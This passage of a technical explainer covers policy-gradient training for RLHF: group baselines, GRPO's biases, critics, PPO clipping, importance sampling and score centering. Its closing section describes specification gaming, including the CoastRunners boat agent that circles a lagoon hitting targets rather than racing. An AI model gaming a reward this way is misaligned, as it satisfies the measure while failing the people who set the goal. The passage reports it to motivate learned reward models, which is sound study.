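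It is simpler to subtract the mean of the whole group, $\bar{R}$. This breaks the independence condition, since each response contributes to its own baseline, but the damage is harmless. The response's own reward makes up $1/G$ of the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes $1/G$ of the gradient on average. The two advantages differ by a constant factor:

$$R(x, y_i) - b_i = \frac{G}{G-1}\left(R(x, y_i) - \bar{R}\right)$$

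With four responses in the group, using the group mean as the baseline gives an estimate that averages three quarters of the true gradient. This average points in the right direction, and a higher learning rate makes up for its smaller size.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024 and used for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This table shows all three advantages for a group of four draws:

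| Response | Reward | Leave-one-out | Group mean | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | −1.33 | −1 | −1.41 |
| C | 2 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.41 |

The factor $G/(G-1)$ is the same for every prompt, but the standard deviation varies. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to prompts on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail. Suppose rewards are 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If one response in eight is correct, the standard deviation is 0.33 and the division triples the advantages. If four in eight are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the division doubles them.

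*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out the effect of this division in the limit of large groups. If $p$ is the chance of a correct answer to a prompt, GRPO raises the average of $2 \arcsin \sqrt{p}$ instead of the average of $p$. This gives an improvement on a prompt a weight of $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 2 when half the answers are correct and about 10 when one in a hundred is. Both objectives are highest when the policy solves every prompt, but they differ in which prompts most influence learning before then. The extra weight on hard prompts may be useful. Lambert notes that a prompt with only a few correct answers can provide a strong training signal, which removing the division weakens.

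Dividing by the standard deviation is harder to justify when rewards are continuous, as they are with a reward model. If the two responses in a group earn 1.00 and 1.01, GRPO assigns them advantages of −1 and 1, the same as if they had earned 0 and 2. The difference of 0.01 may be noise, but it changes the policy as much as a real difference would.

Liu and colleagues found another bias, which arises because GRPO divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong 1,000-token answer therefore gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong 100-token answer, so the policy learns to give longer answers when it is wrong. Among correct answers, the division favours short ones. Five popular open-source PPO implementations had the same flaw, and some of them predate GRPO.

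The proposed fix, Dr. GRPO (for "done right"), drops both divisions. This leaves the group-mean advantage, which matches RLOO's up to the constant factor. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems with both versions. Under GRPO, responses kept getting longer after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made wrong answers substantially shorter, without hurting accuracy. Many researchers had taken the growing responses of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an earlier version of DeepSeek-R1, as a sign that the model was learning to reason at length. This experiment suggests that part of the growth came from the loss, though it doesn't establish how much.

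### When all rewards in a group are equal

If every response in a group earns the same reward, each reward equals the group mean, so all the advantages are zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. This is correct when the policy can't do better or worse on that prompt, but it also happens by chance. In the example, A's reward of 1 is slightly above the policy's average of 0.9, but four draws of A give no gradient because the advantages depend only on differences within the group.

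When rewards are either 0 or 1, all the rewards in a group are often equal. If the policy answers a prompt correctly 5% of the time, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no correct answer. At a success rate of 0.1%, 99% of groups contain none, so the policy learns almost nothing about the problems it most needs to learn. Larger groups or easier prompts help.

Some training programs discard groups whose responses all get the same reward and keep only the mixed ones. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that this distorts the advantages. Correct responses get too little credit on difficult prompts and too much on easy ones, and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't correct this. With a 5% success rate and groups of eight, the mixed groups have an average success rate of about 15%, so a wrong answer falls, on average, almost three times as far below the group average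 as it should.

Without the division by the standard deviation, this bias changes the size of a prompt's average gradient but not its direction, because the discarded groups had a gradient of zero. Here the average becomes about three times as large, because only a third of the groups remain. In effect, discarding equal groups is another way of giving extra weight to very hard and very easy prompts.

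### Credit for individual tokens

RLOO and GRPO give every token in a response the same advantage, so a clumsy phrase in a good answer becomes more likely along with the rest. The errors cancel on average, because the phrase also appears in worse answers, but this takes many samples.

The noise grows with the length of the response. A response's score vector is the sum of its tokens' score vectors. Each of these averages to zero given the tokens before it, so the cross terms vanish and the average squared length of the sum is the sum of the average squared lengths. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and each token contributes at most $C$ to this sum, the estimate's variance for a response with $H$ tokens is at most $CH$. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) use this bound in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* and measure the noise in simulated control tasks as the variance divided by the squared length of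 the average estimate. For GRPO on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, this ratio rose from 144 with episodes of 5 actions to 4,032 with episodes of 200. In the three-response example, the ratio is 6.9 without a baseline and 2.5 with one.

A value function helps assign credit to individual tokens. For a partial response $s$, the value $V(s)$ is the expected reward if the policy completes the response from there. PPO, the algorithm of the classic RLHF pipeline, trains a second network, the critic, to predict this value after every token. The critic is usually another copy of the language model, modified to output a single number, and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and the eventual rewards. The value depends only on the prompt and the earlier tokens, so it is a valid baseline for the next token.

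Appending a token to a text has only one possible result. The advantage of a token is therefore the change in value it brings about:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

The reward $r_t$ is zero until the final token, after which there is no further value to add. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE) combines these changes, giving less weight to those further in the future:

$$\hat{A}_t = \delta_t + \lambda\, \delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2 \delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

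The setting $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, and the formula assumes no discounting. Suppose response C has three tokens, and the critic predicts 0.9 before the first token, 1.4 after the first and 0.6 after the second. The response ends after the third token and receives a reward of 2.

| Token | Value before | Value after | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.5$ | $\lambda = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
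| First | 0.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| Second | 1.4 | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Third | 0.6 | 2 (reward) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the second token is blamed for the drop in the critic's prediction from 1.4 to 0.6. With $\lambda = 1$, the later predictions cancel, leaving the reward minus the value before the token, and the second token is credited because the response turned out better than predicted. Which is better depends on whether the 0.6 was accurate. If all the critic's predictions are exact, every $\lambda$ gives the true gradient on average, and lower settings usually have less noise. If they are wrong, any $\lambda$ below 1 biases the gradient, and more samples don't remove the bias. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic is only a baseline, so its errors add noise but no bias.

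Choosing $\lambda$ takes more care when responses are long. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.95, the actual reward has a weight of less than $10^{-22}$ in the advantage of the first token in a 1,000-token response, so the update for that token depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Some recent methods therefore move $\lambda$ closer to 1 as responses get longer.

### How good critics are

A critic can be worse than no critic. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, measured critics by their explained variance, the share of the variation in rewards that the predictions account for:

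$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\operatorname{Var}(R - V(s))}{\operatorname{Var}(R)}$$

A critic that always predicts the same value has an explained variance of zero. If the explained variance is negative, subtracting the critic's predictions makes the advantages more variable than subtracting a constant would. When Pan and colleagues trained a language model with PPO on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, the critic did no better than a constant for about the first 150 steps, and the policy made little progress. In another game, they added noise to the outputs of a fully trained critic, and performance fell steadily as the noise increased, which is good evidence that bad critics cause bad training.

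*From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tested PPO critics on simulated household tasks and online shopping, and found that their predictions worsened the further a decision lay from the end of the episode. For the earliest decisions, the critics were hardly better than chance at identifying the better of two actions. Token-level credit would be most useful for these decisions, because their effects are hardest to see in the final reward.

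*T1* (2026), a system that trains models to work in a computer terminal, trains its critic for a full pass over the tasks before the policy takes its first step and sets $\lambda$ to 1. In a test with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's increased explained variance from −39 to 0.11.

Pan and colleagues instead propose using the critic when its explained variance is positive and the group mean otherwise. Their method beat PPO and GRPO on all four tasks, with a success rate of 60% on Sokoban against 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. These figures are each method's best result during training, on only 32 test problems per task with 16 attempts each, so the exact margins are uncertain.

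### Whether RLHF needs PPO

PPO was the standard algorithm for RLHF until about 2024. Besides the critic, it includes clipping, which limits how far an update can change the policy. A typical set-up keeps four large models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Ahmadian and colleagues asked in 2024 how much of this was necessary. They trained Pythia (6.9 billion parameters) to summarise Reddit posts, and both Pythia and Llama (7 billion) to hold helpful and harmless conversations. For each combination of task and model, all methods used the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' responses with reference responses from the datasets. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the trained model's response.

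| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| REINFORCE, running-average baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Token-level policy gradient, learned baseline | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |

The size of PPO's deficit probably reflects these particular runs more than the algorithm. In the dialogue task with Llama, PPO's responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO, so the PPO run had apparently converged on very short answers. Ahmadian and colleagues tried only two learning rates for PPO and three for RLOO. They also used a language model as the judge and did not check its verdicts against human judgments.

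Their tests inside PPO are more convincing because they change one part at a time. The reward fell steadily as $\lambda$ went from 1 to 0, so relying more on the critic's intermediate predictions lowered performance. Removing the clipping, which had affected less than 5% of the loss, made no meaningful difference. These results fit their view that a pretrained model starts with most of its probability on a few tokens. After the first token, their fine-tuned Llama put about 60% of its probability on the most likely next token and over 90% on the top 16, which leaves little randomness for a critic to reduce.

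Practice moved the same way. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes the standard recipe for reasoning models as replacing PPO's critic with a baseline from several responses to the same prompt. But responses have become much longer since 2024, and critics have become popular again for some tasks. In Pan and colleagues' tests, PPO clearly beat GRPO on two grid games and a shopping task, with 61% against 23% on one of the games, while GRPO was slightly ahead on mathematics. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) found the two nearly tied on tasks for language agents. PPO averaged 34.6 and GRPO 34.7 in one set of results, and in another PPO averaged 40.5 and GRPO 39.5. GRPO's reward sometimes collapsed abruptly during training. PPO was steadier but slower, because its critic needed time to become useful.

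Wei and colleagues offer an explanation for the conflicting results. The expected squared error of a gradient estimate is the squared length of its bias plus its variance divided by the batch size. A critic lowers the variance but can add bias. It therefore helps in small batches, where the variance dominates, but in large batches only the bias is left. They compared PPO's and GRPO's advantage estimates in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models, using the same policy loss for both. On mathematics problems, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16 responses, but GRPO matched or beat every version of PPO with batches of 1,024. On long tasks in a computer terminal, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the methods tied at 2,048.

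Computing time follows the same pattern. On the terminal tasks, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 in about a quarter of the computing time (91 GPU-hours against 342). At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18 to 29% less computing time. Each terminal result comes from a single training run, so small differences there mean little, but the advantage also shifted from PPO to GRPO as batches grew in most of the control tasks, which had five runs each.

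These results may not carry over to RLHF. Wei and colleagues gave their critics information hidden from the policy, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem or the tests that would grade a terminal task. A request to explain why the sky is blue has no reference answer or tests, so a critic in RLHF would have to predict the reward from the text alone. The rewards also came from automatic checks rather than a model of human preferences. The 2024 experiments are more relevant to short conversational responses, and they favour RLOO or plain REINFORCE with a baseline. For long tasks in which each attempt takes a lot of compute, a good critic can be worth training.

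## When the samples come from a slightly different model

The gradient formula assumes that responses are sampled from the policy being trained. In practice, one copy of the model, the sampler, generates the responses, and another, the trainer, computes the gradients and updates the weights. The two copies should be identical, but they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token.

One cause is data reuse. Generating responses is slow, so many programs take several gradient steps on each batch. Lambert gives one to four as the common range. After the first step, the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the batch.

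Another cause is stale weights. Answers from reasoning models can run to 100,000 tokens or more, and if the trainer waited for the slowest answer in every batch, most of the hardware would sit idle. Asynchronous systems therefore generate and train at the same time, and the sampler gets new weights only periodically. Some coding tasks last hours or days, so a single response can contain tokens from several versions of the model (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026, *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*).

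The copies produce different results even when their weights are the same. The sampler usually runs on software built for fast generation, such as vLLM, and the trainer on software built for computing gradients. Computers round after every operation, so the order of additions can change the result. In one 4-bit number format, (0.5 + 0.5) + 2 is 3, but 0.5 + (0.5 + 2) is 2, because the format has no 2.5 and rounds it down. The sampler handles one token at a time and the trainer a whole response at once, so they often add the same numbers in different orders. Many systems also quantize the sampler, storing its numbers with fewer bits to save time and memory, which makes the results differ more. Engineers can force both programs to add in the same order, but generation then uses the hardware less efficiently.

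### Importance sampling

In the example with three responses, the trainer gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that the sampler gives them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The batch then contains too few draws of A and too many of B. Importance sampling corrects this by giving each draw a weight. Write $q$ for the sampler's probabilities and $\pi_\theta$ for the trainer's, and leave out the prompt. For any quantity $f(y)$,

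$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[f(y)] = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\, f(y) = \sum_y q(y)\, \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{q(y)}\, f(y) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\rho(y)\, f(y)\right]$$

The factor $\rho(y) = \pi_\theta(y)/q(y)$ is the importance ratio. Putting the reward times the score vector in place of $f$ gives the policy gradient as an average over the sampler's responses:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_q\left[\rho(y)\, R(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y)\right]$$

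In the example the ratios are 1.25, 0.75 and 1. With these weights, the average over the sampler's draws is $(0.05, -0.27, 0.22)$, which is the true gradient.

The derivation requires the sampler to give nonzero probability to every response the trainer could produce. Top-p sampling, a common setting, violates this because it excludes the least likely tokens before each draw. The ratio must also use the probabilities the sampler actually drew from, but some software reports different ones.

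Unequal weights make the estimate noisier. A standard measure of this noise is the effective sample size, which is the number of draws divided by the average squared ratio. In the example, the average squared ratio is 1.05, so 100 draws from the sampler give about as precise an estimate as 95 draws from the trainer.

### Ratios for whole responses and for tokens

The ratio for a response of many tokens is the product of its token ratios, so small differences multiply. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each with the mismatch from the example and independent of the others. The average squared ratio is then $1.05^{100}$, or about 131, and 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of only about eight. The mismatch can be worse in real systems. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) ran a sampler with 8-bit weights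 and found that the two copies' log-probabilities for long responses differed by 8.9, a factor of about 7,300 in probability. Weighting whole responses gives the right gradient on average, but a few responses with huge ratios can dominate the batch.

Most methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio,

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

and never multiply the ratios together. This is much steadier, but it corrects only the choice of the current token. The text before the token still comes from the sampler, and so does the text after it. Suppose an early line of a proof leads to a correct answer 30% of the time when the sampler finishes the proof, and 80% of the time when the trainer does. The token-level update credits the line with 30%.

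Han and Hu show that this update follows the gradient of a surrogate objective:

$$\hat{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q,\; a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[A^q(s, a)\right]$$

Here $s$ is a partial response from the sampler (the expectation sums over all positions in the response), $a$ is a next token chosen by the trainer, and $A^q(s, a)$ is the token's advantage if the sampler then writes the rest. When the sampler and trainer are close, a small step that raises $\hat{J}$ produces a policy better than the sampler. But if the sampler is stale and worse than the current trainer, the new policy can be better than the sampler and still worse than the current trainer.

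### PPO's clipped objective

PPO uses token ratios and limits how far repeated steps on one batch can push them. For each token, it maximises

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\;\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1 - \varepsilon,\, 1 + \varepsilon)\, \hat{A}_t\right)$$

The clip function moves any ratio outside the range $[1 - \varepsilon, 1 + \varepsilon]$ to the nearest limit, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2. The gradient of $\rho_t$ is $\rho_t$ times the token's score vector, so when the first term is the minimum, the token gets an ordinary policy gradient step with an importance weight. If the minimum is instead a clipped term, the token's objective is constant and its gradient is zero.

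| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | Step makes the token more likely | No gradient |
| 0.8 to 1.2 | Step makes the token more likely | Step makes the token less likely |
| Above 1.2 | No gradient | Step makes the token less likely |

Suppose a token has a positive advantage and a sampler probability of 0.30. PPO raises its probability to about 0.36 and then stops. If updates for other tokens have meanwhile cut its probability to 0.20, the ratio is 0.67 and PPO still raises it. This requires the minimum, because with clipping alone the objective would also be flat at a ratio of 0.67 and the token would contribute no gradient.

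If a token has a negative advantage, PPO lowers its probability from 0.30 to about 0.24 and then stops. If the probability has risen instead, PPO keeps pushing it down with a weight equal to the ratio, which has no upper limit. Some implementations therefore drop such tokens once the ratio passes 3.

Clipping removes the gradient that would push a token's ratio further past the limit, but it does not pull the ratio back, so updates for other tokens can still carry it well past the limit. Clipping also has no effect on the first step after a fresh batch if the sampling and training copies of the model match exactly, because every ratio is then 1. With one step per batch, PPO's policy update is therefore the plain policy gradient.

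The limits apply to the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so they restrict rare tokens most. A token with probability 0.01 reaches the upper limit at 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Lambert warns that a rare token may start a key step of reasoning, and losing its gradient can keep the model from learning that step. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28.

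GRPO keeps PPO's clipped objective and changes only the advantage. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean over the whole response and clips that mean. CISPO (clipped importance sampling policy optimisation) clips the importance weight instead of the objective and treats the weight as a constant, so every token keeps a gradient. Truncated importance sampling is similar but only caps the weight from above, and masked importance sampling drops tokens with extreme ratios. The table gives the limits Marek and Ryabinin used when they compared these methods.

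| Method | What it limits | Range | Outside the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ratio of each token | 0.8 to 1.2 | No gradient if the ratio has already moved in the direction of the advantage |
| GSPO | Geometric mean over the response | 0.9997 to 1.0004 | The same, for all tokens of the response |
| CISPO and truncated importance sampling | Weight of each token | Up to 2 | Weight stays at 2 |
| Masked importance sampling | Weight of each token | 0.5 to 5 | Token drops out |

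GSPO's range looks tiny because it applies to a per-token average. For a response of 1,000 tokens, a mean ratio of 1.0004 means the whole response is about 1.5 times as likely.

### Drift and signal

Suppose every response in the example earns a reward of 1. There is nothing to learn, and the true gradient is zero. But if the program averages the trainer's score vectors over the sampler's draws without any correction, it gets

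$$0.4\,(0.5, -0.3, -0.2) + 0.4\,(-0.5, 0.7, -0.2) + 0.2\,(-0.5, -0.3, 0.8) = (-0.1,\, 0.1,\, 0)$$

A policy's score vectors average to zero only over samples drawn from that policy. When the samples come from the sampler instead, each entry of the trainer's average score vector is the sampler's probability minus the trainer's, so the update moves the trainer towards the sampler.

Marek and Ryabinin build their account of unstable training on this case. Fix the text so far, let $s$ be the trainer's score vector for the next token, and let $\bar{s}$ be its average over the sampler's choices. The definition of covariance splits the expected update into two parts:

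$$\mathbb{E}_q[R\, s] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q[R]\;\bar{s}}_{\text{drift}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Cov}_q(R,\, s)}_{\text{signal}}$$

The drift depends on the rewards only through their average, so all the information about which token led to which reward is in the signal. With the usual rewards of 1, 0 and 2, the sampler's average reward is 0.8, and the parts are as follows.

| | A | B | C |
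|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | −0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Signal | 0.08 | −0.32 | 0.24 |
| Uncorrected update (sum of the two) | 0 | −0.24 | 0.24 |
| True gradient | 0.05 | −0.27 | 0.22 |

In this case, the signal alone and the uncorrected update both miss the true gradient by about 0.06. If we add 10 to every reward, the signal stays the same, but the drift grows to $(-1.08, 1.08, 0)$ and the uncorrected update makes the wrong answer B more likely.

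In reinforcement learning, drift also builds up over many steps, because the sampler is a distorted copy of the trainer and keeps receiving the trainer's new weights. If the sampler never changed, the trainer would come to match it and the drift would stop. This is why supervised fine-tuning on another model's responses is stable, even if the two models differ greatly. With constant rewards and a learning rate of 1, one step moves the trainer from $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to about $(0.46, 0.34, 0.20)$. If the distortion shifts each logit by a fixed amount, the refreshed sampler moves to $(0.36, 0.44, 0.20)$, and the gap is as wide as before. Repeating this eventually gives B nearly all the probability, although no response is better than any other.

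Marek and Ryabinin tested how updating the sampler affects training, using a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number by arithmetic. They added a small fixed distortion to the sampler's weights. When the sampler kept receiving the trainer's weights, rewards of 1 and 0 were the least stable, and rewards minus the group mean were the most stable. When the sampler never changed, only rewards of 1 and 0 trained stably. This fits the drift account, since drift is largest when the average reward is far from zero and does lasting harm only if the sampler changes. Negative rewards fail with a fixed sampler for a different reason, which is that the loss on old responses can fall without limit.

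Subtracting the group mean reduces the drift but does not remove it, because the advantages average to zero over the responses to a prompt but not over the continuations of a particular partial response. After a sound first half, the expected advantage is positive and the drift moves the trainer towards the sampler, whereas after a mistake the expected advantage is negative and the drift moves the trainer away.

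### Score centering

The remedy that Marek and Ryabinin propose, score centering, subtracts the average score vector at each position:

$$\tilde{s} = s - \bar{s}$$

In the example, A's score vector changes from $(0.5, -0.3, -0.2)$ to $(0.6, -0.4, -0.2)$. The centered vectors average to zero over the sampler's draws, so the drift disappears and only the signal remains. A critic that exactly predicted the expected reward of every partial response would have the same effect on average, but centering needs no critic. It also needs no ratios, so a rare token cannot make the update extremely large. The remaining error comes from computing the covariance over the sampler's choices instead of the trainer's.

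Importance sampling without a cap also removes drift, but capping the ratios brings some of it back. If A's ratio of 1.25 is capped at 1.1, a constant reward of 1 produces an average update of about $(-0.03, 0.02, 0.01)$. The two corrections can be combined by applying the capped weights first and then centering.

Computing $\bar{s}$ requires the sampler's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. For 1,024 responses of 32,000 tokens each, these probabilities would fill about 20 terabytes. Marek and Ryabinin store only the 128 most likely tokens at each position and fill in the rest from the trainer's probabilities, rescaled so that the whole distribution sums to 1. This matched full centering in all their tests and added less than 1% to the running time. But Li and colleagues found that reporting the 128 probabilities in vLLM doubled the generation time and lengthened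 the whole training step from about 53 to 62 seconds.

The main experiments compared the corrections one at a time on top of REINFORCE with a group-mean baseline. In the first set, a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on Countdown while fixed random noise distorted the sampler's weights. Truncated importance sampling was stable at the lowest noise level but collapsed after about 180 steps at the middle level and about 40 steps at the highest. At the highest level, only runs with score centering trained stably.

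When the sampler used 8-bit integers, score centering again did best, alone or in combination. When the sampler received new weights only every 64 steps, centering combined with truncated or masked importance sampling beat centering alone. PPO and DAPO still worked with the stale sampler but collapsed with the 8-bit one.

In the largest test, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on mathematics problems. With a sampler in an 8-bit floating-point format, even training with the uncorrected policy gradient was stable over 800 steps, and the model solved 58% of the training problems. When the sampler also stored its memory of earlier tokens in 4 bits, the uncorrected run collapsed within 200 steps, while score centering reached 52% and truncated importance sampling 51%. In the harshest setting, with an 8-bit integer sampler and a 4-bit integer memory, score centering reached 30%, truncated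 importance sampling 12% and every other method less than 5%.

Centering clearly helps when the mismatch is severe, but it is less certain whether it matters in ordinary training. Marek and Ryabinin deliberately exaggerated the mismatch because, when it was mild, the best methods were indistinguishable in the runs they had the resources for. They argue that mild mismatch does the same damage over a longer time, but responses in their runs had at most 1,024 tokens and no run was long enough to test this. The method has spread anyway. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) combined it with masked importance sampling in *s³* to train teams of cooperating agents, and Lambert writes that many leading laboratories have quietly reported using it.

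### When a group-mean baseline is enough

Han and Hu worked out when centering changes anything for a program that already subtracts the group mean $\bar{R}$. Suppose the program uses one ratio per response, with or without a cap. Let $s_i$ be the weighted score vector of response $i$, and let $c$ be the average that centering would subtract. Then

$$\sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})(s_i - c) = \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, s_i - c \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R}) = \sum_i (R_i - \bar{R})\, s_i$$

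because the differences from the group mean add up to zero. Centering makes no difference to the update, even in a single batch. The three-response example belongs here, since each response is one action, and a group-mean baseline would remove its drift completely.

The cancellation fails when there is one ratio per token. Each response passes through its own sequence of partial texts, so the amount to subtract varies between responses instead of being a common constant $c$. Without centering, the estimate contains an extra term, the covariance between the reward and these amounts. This term vanishes if the program uses the token ratios without a cap, because the weighted score vectors then average to zero at every position. Centering is therefore useful when a program caps, masks or omits token-level ratios, as most current systems do.

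### Rounding errors and stale weights

Marek and Ryabinin's results leave a puzzle, because the best correction depended on where the mismatch came from. Li and colleagues investigated this by computing a third probability for each token, $\pi_{\text{old}}$, using the trainer's software with the sampler's weights. The logarithm of the ratio then splits exactly:

$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{q(y_t)} = \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{q(y_t)}}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

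In 40-step runs on Countdown, the numerical discrepancy of an 8-bit sampler stayed near 0.02 per token, while the policy lag of a stale sampler grew a hundredfold. The table shows final test accuracy for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, which started at 8.2% and reached 46.5% when the sampler closely matched the trainer.

| Correction | 8-bit sampler | Stale sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
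| Truncated importance sampling | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centering | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

Li and colleagues argue that the trainer's own updates produce the lag, so an error in one update increases the lag, which then makes the next error larger. For example, if training has already halved the probability of a bad token and the stale sampler draws it again, importance sampling gives that draw a weight of one half, but score centering keeps lowering the token's probability at full strength. Consistent with this, tokens with negative advantages had nearly twice the lag of tokens with positive advantages under centering, and about the same lag under importance sampling. The numerical discrepancy is not part of this loop, so removing its drift is enough.

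Importance sampling breaks the loop only while the ratios stay moderate. In the runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the effective sample size fell below half the batch size and training went off course, both at step 11.

How well PPO handles samples from a different model depends on which policy's probabilities are in the denominator of its ratio. Li and colleagues used the trainer's weights from just before each batch, so the clip did not account for the lag that had already built up, and accuracy with a stale sampler fell to zero. Marek and Ryabinin divided by the sampler's recorded probabilities, and their PPO runs did not collapse. Li and colleagues attribute PPO's failure with quantized samplers to a numerical discrepancy outside the ratio. That explanation can't apply to Marek and Ryabinin's runs, where using the recorded probabilities includes the discrepancy in the ratio. Marek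 and Ryabinin's explanation, that PPO's limits suit gradual policy changes and not rounding errors, fits those runs better.

Li and colleagues used this analysis to build a method that corrects the numerical discrepancy by centering, limits the effect of the lag by clipping, and sends the trainer's weights to the sampler whenever the effective sample size falls below half. With the 1.7-billion-parameter model and a stale sampler, it reached 51.9% accuracy, compared with 57.6% for training with a matching sampler. There is little evidence that it improves on simpler methods. Truncated importance sampling with centering was slightly more accurate in all three settings where they also ran it, and the new method's training steps took about twice as long as those of importance sampling alone.

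When the sampler did not receive fresh weights, two of three runs ended with lower accuracy than the untrained model, although the usual divergence measure, computed on the sampler's texts, looked normal. The trainer had shifted probability to tokens that the stale sampler rarely drew. Ratios, clipping and centering all act on the sampler's text, so they can't correct a fault that doesn't appear there. Detecting it requires responses from the trainer itself.

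Bai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Regularized Score Centering*, try to prevent such departures by adding a penalty that grows as the trainer's next-token probabilities move away from the sampler's. They tested it mainly on tasks in which a model acts over many steps, where an early choice affects which pages, tools and rewards come later. Combined with truncated importance sampling, it gave the best final results on all six of these tasks. On AppWorld, a test of operating simulated apps, it improved the average score by 14.3% over centering without the penalty. On the instruction-following game BabyAI, it scored 9.9 times as much as the best competing method, which suggests that the competing methods barely learned the game.

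This deduction keeps the policy near the sampler, whereas the KL penalty in the classic RLHF pipeline keeps it near a frozen reference model. Because the sampler receives new weights during training, the deduction limits how far the policy can move from the model that generated its data, but not how far it can move over the whole run.

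## What hand-written rewards can and cannot express

The policy gradient needs a reward for every sampled response. The oldest way to supply one is a hand-written reward, a rule or program that turns behaviour into a number, such as the scoring rules of a video game or a script that tests code. The values of 1, 0 and 2 in the example were easy to set because they cover only three known responses. A hand-written reward has to give a sensible number to any response the policy may produce, including those its writer did not anticipate.

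RLHF replaces the rule with a model of human judgements. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. Training raises whatever the rule measures, whether or not people want it.
2. For many tasks, nobody can write a rule that measures what people want.
3. People can still recognise a good result when they see one.

### Training raises what the rule measures

The policy gradient depends on the reward of each response but not on what the reward was meant to encourage. Suppose a rule for the question about the sky gives one point for each of the terms "sunlight", "wavelength" and "scattering". The curt answer A uses one of them, the wrong answer B uses all three, and the clear answer C uses two. The expected reward under this rule is 1.8, and its gradient is $(-0.40, 0.36, 0.04)$. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises the expected reward to 2.10. But the expected reward under the original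 values of 1, 0 and 2 falls from 0.9 to 0.77, because nearly all the probability that A loses goes to B.

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players understand the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the others, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the points would reflect success in the race, so they trained the agent to maximise them. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet earned on average 20% more points than human players. Behaviour that satisfies a rule as written without producing the intended result is called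 specification gaming.

DeepMind (2020) treats the target points as a shaping reward, which is a reward for steps on the way to a goal. An untrained agent almost never finishes a race, so a reward for finishing alone would provide almost no gradient. But shaping can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based", meaning that every position has a value and the agent's reward is the change in value as it moves. If the value were the distance covered along the course, a boat would gain points going forwards and lose as many going back, so a full circle would earn nothing. Although the boat race is good evidence that training raises what the rule measures, it is therefore weak evidence that no rule could have worked.

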